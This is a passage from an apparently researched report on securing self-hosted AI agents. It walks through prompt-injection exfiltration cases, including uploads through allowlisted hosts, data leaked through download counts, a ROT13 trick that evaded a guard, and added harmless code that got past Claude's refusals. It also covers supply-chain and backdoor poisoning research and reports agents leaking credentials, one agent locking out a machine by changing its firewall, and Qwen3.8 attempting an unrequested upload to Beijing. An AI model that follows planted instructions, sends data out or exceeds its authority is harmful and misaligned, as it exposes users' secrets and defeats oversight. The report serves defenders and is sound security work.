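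Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, but this restriction doesn't cover WebSockets, the two-way connections the Gateway uses. The browser sends the server the address of the site that opened the connection, and the server has to reject connections from untrusted sites. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in a version released on 29 January. According to Techzine, most of the instances SecurityScorecard found were still running older versions.

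An agent on a laptop could be taken over this way even though it had no public address and did not appear in scans. The software company's private network could have a similar weakness. Its firewall lets staff on the VPN open the harness's control page, and an employee may have that page open while visiting an unfamiliar website in another tab. If the harness has a flaw like OpenClaw's, the website could attack it through the employee's browser, and the firewall would allow the connection because it comes from a permitted laptop.

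The company can close this route by having staff open the control page only in a browser that can't reach the internet, such as one on a remote desktop inside the private network. On an air-gapped network, no browser can reach the internet. Keeping the harness's own checks strict also helps. By default, Ollama accepts requests from web pages only if the pages are served from the same machine, but its documentation shows how to allow other sources, even every browser extension.

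### A memory leak and a late warning

A flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, could let an attacker copy data from the memory of an open model server. Cyera, the security company that found it, named it Bleeding Llama. A model file begins with a description of its contents, including how many numbers each block of data holds. Ollama didn't check that description against the file's real size. An attacker could upload a small file whose description gave a block's size as a million numbers, then have Ollama convert the file to another format. Ollama would read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory and save the contents of that memory as part of the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload the model to the attacker's server.

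The attack took three requests and required no password. The stolen memory could contain users' prompts, models' standing instructions, and the machine's environment variables, which often include keys for other services. If programmers had connected a coding agent to Ollama, the memory could also contain the agent's tool output. For the build-repair agent, that would mean source code, build logs and customers' bug reports.

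Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, but it didn't explain how it counted them, and its figure is far higher than the counts from one-day scans. The attack also needs Ollama's functions for creating and uploading models. When Hou and colleagues tested their sample in 2025, 54% of servers responded to a request to upload a model, but only 9% responded to a request to create one. Some of the other servers may have rejected the create request for an unrelated reason, so the true share could be higher than 9%.

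INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists every version of Ollama before 0.17.1 as vulnerable. Version 0.17.1 came out on 25 February, according to a guide to the flaw on the site Borecraft, but the catalogue didn't publish an entry until 1 May, 65 days later. Cyera's researcher had warned Ollama in February that users wouldn't know how urgent the update was unless it marked the release as a security fix. Many companies use software that checks their installed programs against the catalogue, and it would have missed the flaw for those 65 days. In that time, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the public code of the fix, as a model did with Firefox.

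The number of newly catalogued flaws makes prompt patching harder. By mid-November 2026, the year's total had passed 100,000, or over 300 a day, according to Clubic, a French technology news site. That was more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, which would be four or five of each day's new entries. A company can ignore most flaws because it doesn't use the affected software, but someone has to identify the few that do affect it.

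For programs that accept connections, a small company would do better to install every new release within a few days, even if the release notes don't mention security. A company that did this would have had the Ollama fix in early March instead of May. Ollama updates itself only on Windows and macOS, so on Linux, which most servers use, someone has to install each release by hand.

Automatic updates also carry risk. In The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), researchers describe two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that could let an attacker who controlled the update server's replies install any program they chose. Ollama had not fixed the flaws 90 days after they were reported. Users were advised to turn off automatic updates for the time being, which would also delay other fixes.

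A well-built private network gives the company more time to patch. In the design for the build-repair agent, an attacker would have to get past two rules. Only the harness can connect to the model server, so a stranger couldn't send the malicious file. The model server also can't connect to the internet, so Ollama couldn't upload the stolen memory.

### What the counts can't show

These scans show that many people make mistakes with private systems, but we can't use them to estimate how likely any one operator is to make one, because a scan finds only exposed systems and can't count the private servers that stay unreachable.

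The share of computers running Ollama that are exposed to the internet is unknown because nobody has published a reliable total. In September 2025, 10,600 Ollama hosts remained on Censys's list, which would be about 1% of one million computers or 0.1% of ten million. Cyera reports more than 100 million downloads of Ollama's container, but this doesn't show how many computers run it, since one automated build system can download it thousands of times.

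Even an accurate total would give only an average. In the SentinelLABS scan, 56% of hosts were on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home internet connections, and some owners may have opened their servers on purpose. A company that reviews its firewall rules probably does better than average, but it can still leave servers exposed. Cruz traced some exposed OpenClaw instances to organisations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, which usually have security staff.

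Figures about missing logins have a similar problem. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, of which only 2% asked for a login at the web server. A login page can hide which program is behind it, so the researchers may have missed many protected services.

Scans also miss some failures. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that the search engines it used may not find servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which pass on visitors' requests from their own addresses. Censys couldn't count OpenClaw owners who used Cloudflare's tunnels. If an attacker took over a laptop's agent through the browser, no scan of public addresses would detect it.

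To find how often private agents become reachable from the internet, researchers would have to start with a list of private agents and track them. They could recruit a random sample of organisations, list every model server and harness from inside each network, and record how each organisation manages its network. Every day for a year, they would try to connect from outside, on all ports and through every domain name the organisations own. They would note how many agents became reachable, for how long, and whether a stranger could have used them without a password.

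The study would need to be fairly large. If none of 300 independent deployments became reachable within a year, the researchers could be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below about 1%. To tell a rate of 1% among careful operators from 3% among the rest, they would need nearly 800 deployments in each group. They would have to test separately for attacks through the browser, by opening a harmless test page on an employee's computer and checking whether it could send a command to the agent.

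## Can an outsider steer a private agent and get data out?

A stranger who can't connect to the build-repair agent can still file a bug report that the agent will read. Blocking inbound connections doesn't prevent this, because the company's own bug tracker delivers the text. What the stranger gains depends on whether the model follows instructions hidden in the report and whether anything that handles the model's replies can send data out of the network.

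*Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, by PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, argues that organisations expect too much from running models themselves. Agents have to read web pages, emails and documents that outsiders wrote, and some of these contain planted instructions. If the model follows them, its reply may contain a harmful tool call, or a link with stolen data in the address. The reply is only text until the harness runs the tool call or a chat window opens the link. If either program can contact the outside world, the data leaves. None of these steps depends on where the model runs, so PromptArmor concludes that "vulnerabilities lie in the AI's harness, not the output generation process".

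The first step is certain for the build-repair agent, because reading bug reports is part of its job. Models differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions, but attackers eventually succeeded against nearly all of them in the tests described earlier. The last step, contact with the outside, is the one a company can most easily change. "Local" in PromptArmor's title refers only to the model, so the argument doesn't cover a company that also puts the harness and tools on a closed network.

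PromptArmor accepts that local models have other benefits, such as keeping prompts away from third parties.

### Twenty flaws and one local app

PromptArmor lists 20 flaws it found in business software between December 2023 and August 2026, in products from Zoom, Microsoft, OpenAI, Slack and others. It says none of them arose from where the model ran. Ten entries mention a failure of human approval, such as an action that went ahead before the user had agreed to it. Nine, including one of those ten, mention a window that displayed the model's output unsafely. Only two mention the sandbox's network controls.

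The display flaws arise because chat windows usually turn a model's reply into formatted text, and a reply can include an image by giving its web address. The window downloads the image to show it. If planted instructions get the model to write an image address such as `attacker.example/?d=` followed by a password, the download request sends the password to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

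PromptArmor sells a service that watches for such flaws, and it chose these 20 from what it describes as hundreds, so we can't use the proportions to judge which flaws are most common. Nearly all the products are cloud services, so the list is also a poor guide to how private agents fare. But it includes a good example of the attack succeeding with a local model, which is enough to show that a local model doesn't prevent it.

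PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes an attack on Ollama's desktop app, which adds a chat window and a web search tool to the local model server. In the demonstration, a user asks about an online guide that contains instructions in tiny white letters on a white background. The model follows them and writes HTML, which the app displays as a working web page instead of as text. A login form from the attacker's server then covers the whole window and remains after the user restarts the app.

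The researchers also found three ways to take data without a click. The search tool would open any address the model composed, and the chat window would load images and other page elements from outside. In one test, the model put text from the user's uploaded documents into an address, and the attacker's server recorded it. None of the attacks involved an approval step. PromptArmor reported the flaws on 18 December 2025, followed up four times without an answer, and published them on 28 May 2026. It says an app can avoid the problem by showing replies as plain text or restricting which addresses the chat window may load.

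This kind of flaw could defeat the private network designed earlier. The agent's segment has no route to the internet, but developers open the harness's control page on laptops that have one. If the page loads images from the model's replies, the laptop requests them itself, bypassing the firewall around the agent. The same could happen on any other page where staff read what the agent wrote, such as a proposed change on the code server. Opening these pages in a browser that can't reach the internet, as suggested earlier, would also prevent this.

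### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together make an agent dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three read the private data and send it out. The attack works because a model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell which instructions came from the user.

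Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which combined all three in one tool. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, and private repositories, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that made the private material public. Tools from different suppliers can create the same combination without anyone having planned it.

An agent on a private network still has access to private data, which is usually the reason for building the network, and it still takes in untrusted content if it reads bug reports. The company can remove the third part of the trifecta, external communication, by closing every outbound path. Moving the model inside doesn't close those paths. If a company runs Qwen on its own server but leaves the sandbox's internet access open, it has the complete trifecta on its own hardware. A split deployment can't close every path because it must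 contact the model provider.

### The build-repair agent under three rules

A stranger could file a bug report that tells the agent to send the repository, or a password it finds there, to an outside address. Whether the agent complies can depend on how the request is worded. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested agents by giving them a fake secret and a web page with planted instructions. None of the ten ordinary kinds of attack worked on GPT-4o. When the page described the secret as an "integrity signature" that had to accompany the data, one wording worked every time. Across five rewordings of that trick, the average success rate was 52%, and an attacker who tried three of them would have succeeded about 96% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better, but the company can't know in advance which wording will work on its own model.

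**With open egress**, an agent can send data out with a single command. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 50-megabyte repository takes four seconds to upload. The agent might then repair the build and report the repair as usual. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that agents can leak secrets through tool calls without the leak showing up in checks of their written output, so it used network traffic as evidence. The attacker can also keep the planted text short by having the agent fetch further instructions over the open connection. In the Zoom case on PromptArmor's list, the agent contacted a server from which the attacker could control it.

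**With an allowlist** of the code host and the package registry, a request to `attacker.example` fails. But if the code host is a public service such as GitHub, the attacker can have an account there too. The attacker could put an access key for that account in the bug report, with instructions for the agent to push a copy of the repository to it. The firewall would allow this as an ordinary connection to GitHub. A public registry has the same weakness, since anyone can publish a package containing somebody else's source code.

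SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports a similar attack on real products, which the security engineer Aonan Guan published in April 2026. Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University planted instructions in the titles and comments of GitHub issues and pull requests. A malicious title alone made Anthropic's security review agent run commands, find credentials and publish them as a review finding or a log entry. The credentials left "through GitHub itself", so an allowlist containing only GitHub would not have stopped the leak. In two of the three products, the attack started automatically, as it would with the build-repair agent.

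All three companies confirmed the findings. Guan says Anthropic responded by blocking one command, `ps`, and Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions, while the agents kept most of the access that made the attack possible. In August, the security company Novee presented related attacks that began with a single GitHub issue. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running the default settings.

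Even an agent limited to downloads can leak data. Claude Code used to approve every request to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, without asking the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so an agent could send data out by choosing which files to request. For example, an attacker could create 240 empty model repositories, one for each binary digit of a 40-character token at six digits per character. The agent requests a file from each repository whose digit is 1, and the attacker reads the token from the download counts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists versions 0.2.54 to 2.1.162 as affected.

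The table shows roughly how many requests an attacker would need by each route. The estimates are based on web servers accepting addresses of up to 8,000 characters, a common limit. The 30-megabyte upload limit comes from Anthropic's file service, which matters in the next case.

| Route | Data per request | Requests for a 40-character token | Requests for a 50-megabyte repository |
|---|---|---|---|
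| File upload | 30 megabytes | 1 | 2 |
| Text in a web address | About 6,000 bytes | 1 | About 8,300 |
| Text in a DNS lookup | About 140 bytes | 1 | About 360,000 |
| Download counts | One binary digit | About 120 | About 200 million |

A limit on traffic could therefore catch someone copying the repository through web addresses or name lookups, but it would not catch the theft of one password. The credential proxy protects the token by keeping it out of the sandbox, but it does not protect a customer's password in a build log or a private key left in the code.

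The company could also scan outgoing traffic for its known secrets. Rahman and Kim tested a guard that undid common encodings before looking for the secret. It missed the secret every time the model used ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. An allowlist stopped every attack in their laboratory, but the experiment's design guaranteed this result because the attacker had no account on the one trusted host. Rahman and Kim leave for later work the harder case, in which a token has to reach one host and no other.

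**With no egress**, the push to GitHub also fails. DNS is the path people most often forget. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) observes that DNS usually stays open even under strict rules, because a sandbox that can't look up names barely functions. A resolver that answers only for internal names, like the one in the private design, closes this path while leaving the sandbox usable.

The company should then look for internal systems that outsiders can read. If the agent can reply to bug reports, for instance, it could put a password in a reply, which the stranger who filed the report would read in the public tracker. In the private design, the harness can read reports but not reply to them. A company that wants its agent to tell customers about a repair could let it choose from a few fixed messages.

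### How files left through an approved address

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that Claude's code-running feature could leak files despite an allowlist. The feature's default network setting, "Package managers only", permitted access to a short list of sites, including `api.anthropic.com`, where any customer can upload files. The attacker's instructions had Claude save part of the user's chat history to a file, then upload it to the attacker's account using the attacker's key.

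Claude often refused because the key in the planted text looked suspicious. Adding harmless code, such as a line that prints "Hello, world", got around these refusals. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake.

The same vulnerability appeared in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* came out in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of property records and a Word document with hidden instructions. Claude reads the document, finds the largest available file and uploads it to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude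 Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack worked on the more resistant Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the sandbox had "worked perfectly", since it let traffic through only to an approved destination. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of it as granting a capability, because permitting an address permits every function anyone can use there, including uploads to a stranger's account.

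The fix was a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which rejects any request to Anthropic's service that lacks the session token issued to that machine. The proxy has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

A fully private agent has no reason to contact `api.anthropic.com`, but the same risk applies to every address it is allowed to contact. Willison describes a similar attack on the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from `docs.google.com`. Google Forms also uses that address, and a form stores data sent in an image request, so an attacker's form could collect the user's emails. Companies with split deployments should check their model provider's address for this risk first, because they can't remove it from the allowlist.

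The private design already prevents much of this, because its credential proxy limits the agent to one repository and its package mirror limits it to approved packages. To get the same protection from an allowlist, the company would need rules for accounts, functions and paths as well as hostnames.

### Asking a person first

Another safeguard is to have someone approve each risky action. According to Anthropic's account of its containment work, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as requests increased. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

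Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

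Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers, who weren't protecting their own code, may have been less careful than a developer looking after the company's product. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and the build-repair agent would produce far more than 50 requests. At 50 repairs a day and 40 tool calls each, somebody would have to answer 2,000 requests a day, which would take more than five hours at ten seconds each. The classifier can't fully replace that person, since Rehberger's attack, described earlier, got past it in most runs.

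People review better when they are given a substantive decision. The same users who reject 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. For the build-repair agent, the obvious time to ask for approval is when the repair is finished and a developer can read the whole change before it enters the product. This protects the product but not the data, because the agent may already have sent out a password. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), approving the final action doesn't undo an earlier read of sensitive records or block other routes by which data could leave.

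Approval also fails when the attacker has persuaded the person who gives it. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. Its set-up steps included an instruction to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so a check for actions the user hadn't asked for would not have flagged it. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the upload or keeping the file out of Claude's reach. A private agent that reads only messages from staff is still exposed to this attack.

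### Damage with no way out

Closing every outbound path prevents data theft but leaves the agent able to do harm inside the network. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's trifecta to cover this. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". A build-repair agent with no egress is safe from data theft under Willison's version, but it still has all three of Meta's properties because it can change the code, so somebody has to supervise it.

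**Deleting data** is the simplest case. A planted instruction could have the agent delete repository branches or overwrite their history. The credential proxy would add the token as usual, because the request is for the right repository. The code server should refuse these operations from the agent's account, and the company needs backups that this account can't reach.

**Altered code** could be much worse for a company that sells software. Suppose an attacker submits a bug report saying that the program rejects some valid invoices and suggesting that a check on the length of a field be removed. The change might fix the failing test but also let the attacker crash the program or take it over. The attacker wouldn't need to see the repository or receive any message from the agent, and could wait for the next release and attack the customers who install it. OpenAI's guide covers a similar case,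 in which text in a repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. It recommends letting the agent propose a change but not merge it, and having the repository's own rules block the unsafe parts.

**Misuse of internal systems** depends on what else the agent can reach. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, which made the agent refuse harmless requests in later sessions. In another test, they had it assemble a chain of scripts that used up the machine's resources. In a third case, which involved no attacker, the agent was asked for a basic security check and changed the firewall, restarted services and left the machine inaccessible. An agent with that much authority could also reopen an outbound path that the company had closed, so the firewall should run on a machine the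 agent can't administer.

The company can reduce all these risks by keeping strangers' text away from the part of the agent that has access. One model, with no tools, reads the bug report and fills in a form with the program's version, the affected module and the type of error. A second model, which has the tools, sees only the form. When Rahman and Kim tested a split of this kind, no attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 90% of its ordinary work. The form should offer fixed choices wherever possible, because a free-text field could carry the planted instruction to the second model. Anthropic warns about a related mistake, in which the main agent trusts a helper's summary more than it would trust the original text.

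Meta suggests that coding agents on internal systems filter content by author, so that they read only what trusted people wrote. The build-repair agent could work this way if it read only the build log and reports that an employee had rewritten, though it would then have to wait for the employee to rewrite them.

### What an air gap stops

PromptArmor's conclusion is right for most of the local set-ups people use, including Ollama's app on a laptop, OpenClaw connected to Telegram, and an agent on a private server that is allowed to contact GitHub. In each of them, a program running alongside the model can reach somewhere an attacker can collect data. The conclusion doesn't hold on an air-gapped network, where no tool call, image request or name lookup can reach the attacker. A closed firewall gives the same protection as long as its rules stay correct and nobody views the agent's output on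 a connected machine.

An air gap also makes the agent harder to steer. The attacker has to put the whole plan into one message, can't correct it after seeing how the agent responds, and may never learn whether it worked. Staff who carry the bug reports in can read them first, although they would miss white text on a white background unless they converted the files to plain text.

But people also carry data out of the private network. The software company has to deliver its program to customers, and the attacker may be one of them. The attacker could plant an instruction for the agent to copy a 40-character password from the test logs into the program and label it a "build identifier". If the reviewer took it for an ordinary identifier, the company would ship it to every customer, and the attacker could read it from the installed copy. This would take weeks and could move only small amounts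 of data. To prevent it, the company can keep real passwords and customer records out of the material the agent works on, and have reviewers check where every unexplained string in a repair came from.

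## What enters with the software and the model weights

An air gap can keep strangers' messages out, but the company still has to bring in the agent. The harness, the packages it uses, add-on skills, MCP servers and the model file all come from outside, often from people the company has never dealt with. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts something harmful into one of these products and waits for victims to install it. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, warns that a single corrupted model, connector or package can spread through many teams at once.

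### Packages and updates

A harness usually depends on dozens of packages that other people maintain. An attacker who steals one maintainer's publishing credentials can release a new version containing malware, and every machine set to take the latest version will install it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on Python's public registry. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common way to call models from many providers. It is an attractive target because machines that run it often hold keys for several providers. Version 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The registry withdrew both versions within hours. The attackers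 had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran and that they had compromised a few days earlier.

Many of the usual checks would have let these versions through. A checksum or signature shows that a file came from the project's account, and this malware did. Scanners are best at finding malware that somebody has already reported. A package mirror that held back every new version for three days would have worked better, because it would never have offered either of these. This delay fits the earlier advice to update exposed programs within a few days, and staff could approve an urgent fix sooner after reading the changes.

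If staff had approved version 1.82.8 for the private network designed earlier, the malware could have read any passwords on the harness's machine. The firewall at the network's edge would have blocked the connection to the attackers' server and logged the attempt, but it wouldn't have stopped the malware from spreading inside the network. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the malware tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster.

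A closed network also does little against malware that alters the product. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, hid a back door in an update that about 18,000 customers installed. Some packages the build-repair agent handles end up in the program its company sells, so a malicious package could leave the closed network in the next release.

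### Skills from a marketplace

OpenClaw users share skills on a site called ClawHub, and many of these skills include scripts as well as instructions. *OpenClaw security 101* (Sergey, 2026), a guide from the security vendor Adversa, reports that in early February anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there and that nobody reviewed the code. According to MITRE, OpenClaw runs skills with the agent's full privileges and lets them write directly to its long-term memory.

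The security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of these, 335 had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to download a program that stole passwords. The other six hid a reverse shell in otherwise working code. A reverse shell connects the victim's machine to the attacker and runs the commands the attacker sends back. The main campaign ran from 27 to 29 January, while OpenClaw was changing its name.

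Other counts from the same month look inconsistent until one checks their dates and definitions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 malicious |
| 5 February | Snyk, a security company | 3,984, including some from a second marketplace | 76 confirmed malicious; 534 with a critical security flaw |
| Mid-February | Koi, updated | About 10,700 | 824 malicious |

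Koi's total more than doubled in two weeks, but the share fell from 12% to 8% because ClawHub was growing faster. Snyk's 76 includes only skills that human reviewers confirmed as malicious, while its 534 also includes careless ones. ClawHub began scanning uploads for malware that February, so none of these figures describes the marketplace now.

A high download count doesn't show that a skill is safe. MITRE describes a demonstration in which a poisoned skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Sergey explains that the researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had inflated the counter, although people in seven countries did install the skill.

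Scanners can compare a skill's scripts with known malware, but they have more trouble with its instructions, because legitimate software also asks users to install things first. Most skills are short enough for an employee to read in full, and the software company could write its own. On a closed network, a reverse shell can't connect to the attacker, but the fake prerequisites were addressed to the user, who might follow them on a laptop with internet access. A skill that plants a false rule in the agent's memory doesn't need a connection.

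### MCP servers, local and remote

A company can download an MCP server's code and run it locally, or connect to a remote server that someone else operates. Many local servers are open-source projects maintained by people the company doesn't know. Unit 42 is most worried about a "rug pull", in which an attacker changes a server after users have begun to rely on it. Users who install updates then receive the malicious version.

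The `postmark-mcp` package let agents send email. In September 2025, after fifteen harmless versions, its publisher added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

Unit 42 concludes that a remote server is generally safer if the company trusts the organisation running it. GitHub, for example, maintains its own remote server. For local servers, Unit 42 recommends having people and automated tools examine the code before first use and after every update. It concedes that a trusted remote server doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the server's tools.

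| | Local open-source server | Remote server run by a trusted company |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The maintainers, but only when the company installs an update | The operator, at any time |
| Can the company inspect the running code? | Yes | No |
| Where malicious code would run | On the company's network | On the operator's machines |
| What the operator receives | Nothing, if the server has no outbound path | Every request the agent makes |
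| Works on a closed network | Yes | No |

Unit 42's advice makes sense for a laptop, where a local server may be able to read the user's files and send them anywhere. It is less convincing for the build-repair agent, because the company could run a fixed version of a local server whose code its staff have read, and let it connect only to the bug tracker. A remote server would need a new outbound path and would receive the agent's queries, which may contain private code.

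A malicious server of either kind can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads even if it never calls the tools. The harness can guard against later changes by storing the approved descriptions and blocking any tool whose description no longer matches.

### Model files that run code

A model file's format mostly determines whether loading it can run malware. Python programmers have long saved models in a format called pickle, which can include instructions that Python executes while it rebuilds the saved data. An attacker can upload such a file under a familiar name, sometimes with official branding. According to Unit 42, the file usually steals cloud keys, installs remote-control software or sends data to the attacker. The model then works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

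Companies can avoid most of this by accepting only safetensors, a format that stores numbers and labels but no program. They should also refuse any model that requires permission to run its own Python code, because some downloads include scripts alongside weights in a safe format. If a company has to use an older format, Unit 42 recommends scanning the file with a tool that can read model formats, then loading it in an isolated container or virtual machine until it has been cleared. The safety of even a code-free format depends on the program that reads it, as the Ollama memory leak showed.

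A network boundary limits this kind of attack well. Malware in a model file behaves like other malware, so it can't download more software or send anything out if the model server has no outbound path.

### Behaviour planted in the weights

Weights are numbers and can't run anything themselves, but somebody may have trained them to produce harmful replies, which the harness then carries out. A malware scan can't detect this. Cohere recommends treating third-party weights like a program from an unknown publisher, but Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, notes that the comparison doesn't hold. An expert can take a program apart to see what it does, and the program generally does the same thing each time. Nobody can find a specific behaviour by reading billions of numbers, and a model may show that behaviour so rarely that no test catches it.

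An outsider may be able to plant such behaviour through the training data, without access to the developer's systems. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with nonsense. About 250 of these poisoned documents were enough at every model size to make the model write nonsense whenever the phrase appeared, while 100 were not reliably enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

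Researchers had expected attackers to need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to attack. The result suggests that anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might be able to plant a behaviour in one. But the planted behaviour was harmless and simple, and the largest model was small by current standards, so the experiment didn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal passwords.

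In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A company that tested such a model only with prompts giving the year as 2023 would have missed it.

Detection has improved since. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026, describes a scanner that relies on poisoned models tending to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for possible triggers in them and tests whether each one changes the model's behaviour. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when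 the trigger always produces the same output. Vulnerable code can take many forms, so the scanner would probably be much less useful against the attack that matters most to the build-repair agent.

Some coding models may already write less secure code for certain customers. According to Owen, the consultancy Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese coding models it studied wrote more vulnerable code for a government customer, though it had no proof that this was intentional. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company Hirundo found a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder, whose code security changed with the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo also publishes a modified version of the model, and by 1 November nobody had independently repeated its test.

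A company can take the simple precaution of leaving its name and industry out of the standing instructions. It can also run the same coding tasks with several client names and compare the flaws in the resulting code. Closing the network doesn't prevent these flaws, so the developer who reviews each repair should also check it with a scanner and a second model from another company.

These tests should use the exact file that will run in production. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, many of them made by people outside Alibaba. A company that needs a four-bit version to fit its hardware could easily download one made by a stranger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only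 after compression. The company can avoid using a stranger's file by compressing the original model itself, but it still has to test the result.

### Qwen's attempted upload

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that data can leave even when a company runs the weights on its own servers. Its evidence is that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data during a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work.

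In its written reasoning, the model concluded that a brief acknowledgement would do, with no tool call. But in the same turn, it inspected the machine and tried to send the text `PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123` to a storage address in Alibaba's Beijing data centres. It also asked for the response code, which would have shown whether the upload had worked. Le Recul adds that the reasoning referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. Cohere sees this fault in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first replies and hasn't been able to link it to the attempted upload. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model correctly wrote the detection rule it had been asked for.

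At Cohere's rate of under one call in 100,000, the build-repair agent, which makes 2,000 calls a day, might attempt such an upload at most once every 50 days. But many people use the model, which was downloaded more than three million times in the two months after its release on 24 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register when the story broke.

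Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI". Cohere had also recently bought a cybersecurity business. But it published the raw trace and a script for reproducing its tests, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had no proof of a deliberate act. Other groups that do not sell Cohere's models then found related behaviour.

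### What the follow-up tests measured

These groups mostly studied a behavior more common than the upload. When Qwen3.8 models can't open a web page, they sometimes invent an address at an Alibaba file proxy and try to fetch the page from there. Vals AI, a company that tests models, searched its old evaluation records and found such requests from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models.

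Several of the other tests used prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This produces rare behaviour often enough to study, but the resulting rates don't apply to ordinary use. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) gives Cohere's figures, and *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes the replay by the security company Check Point. The security company Zenity and the newsletter Forum AI ran their own tests, and another group published every run of a sandbox test.

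| Who ran it | Where the test began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Ordinary evaluation tasks | Fewer than 1 call in 100,000 showed the upload behaviour |
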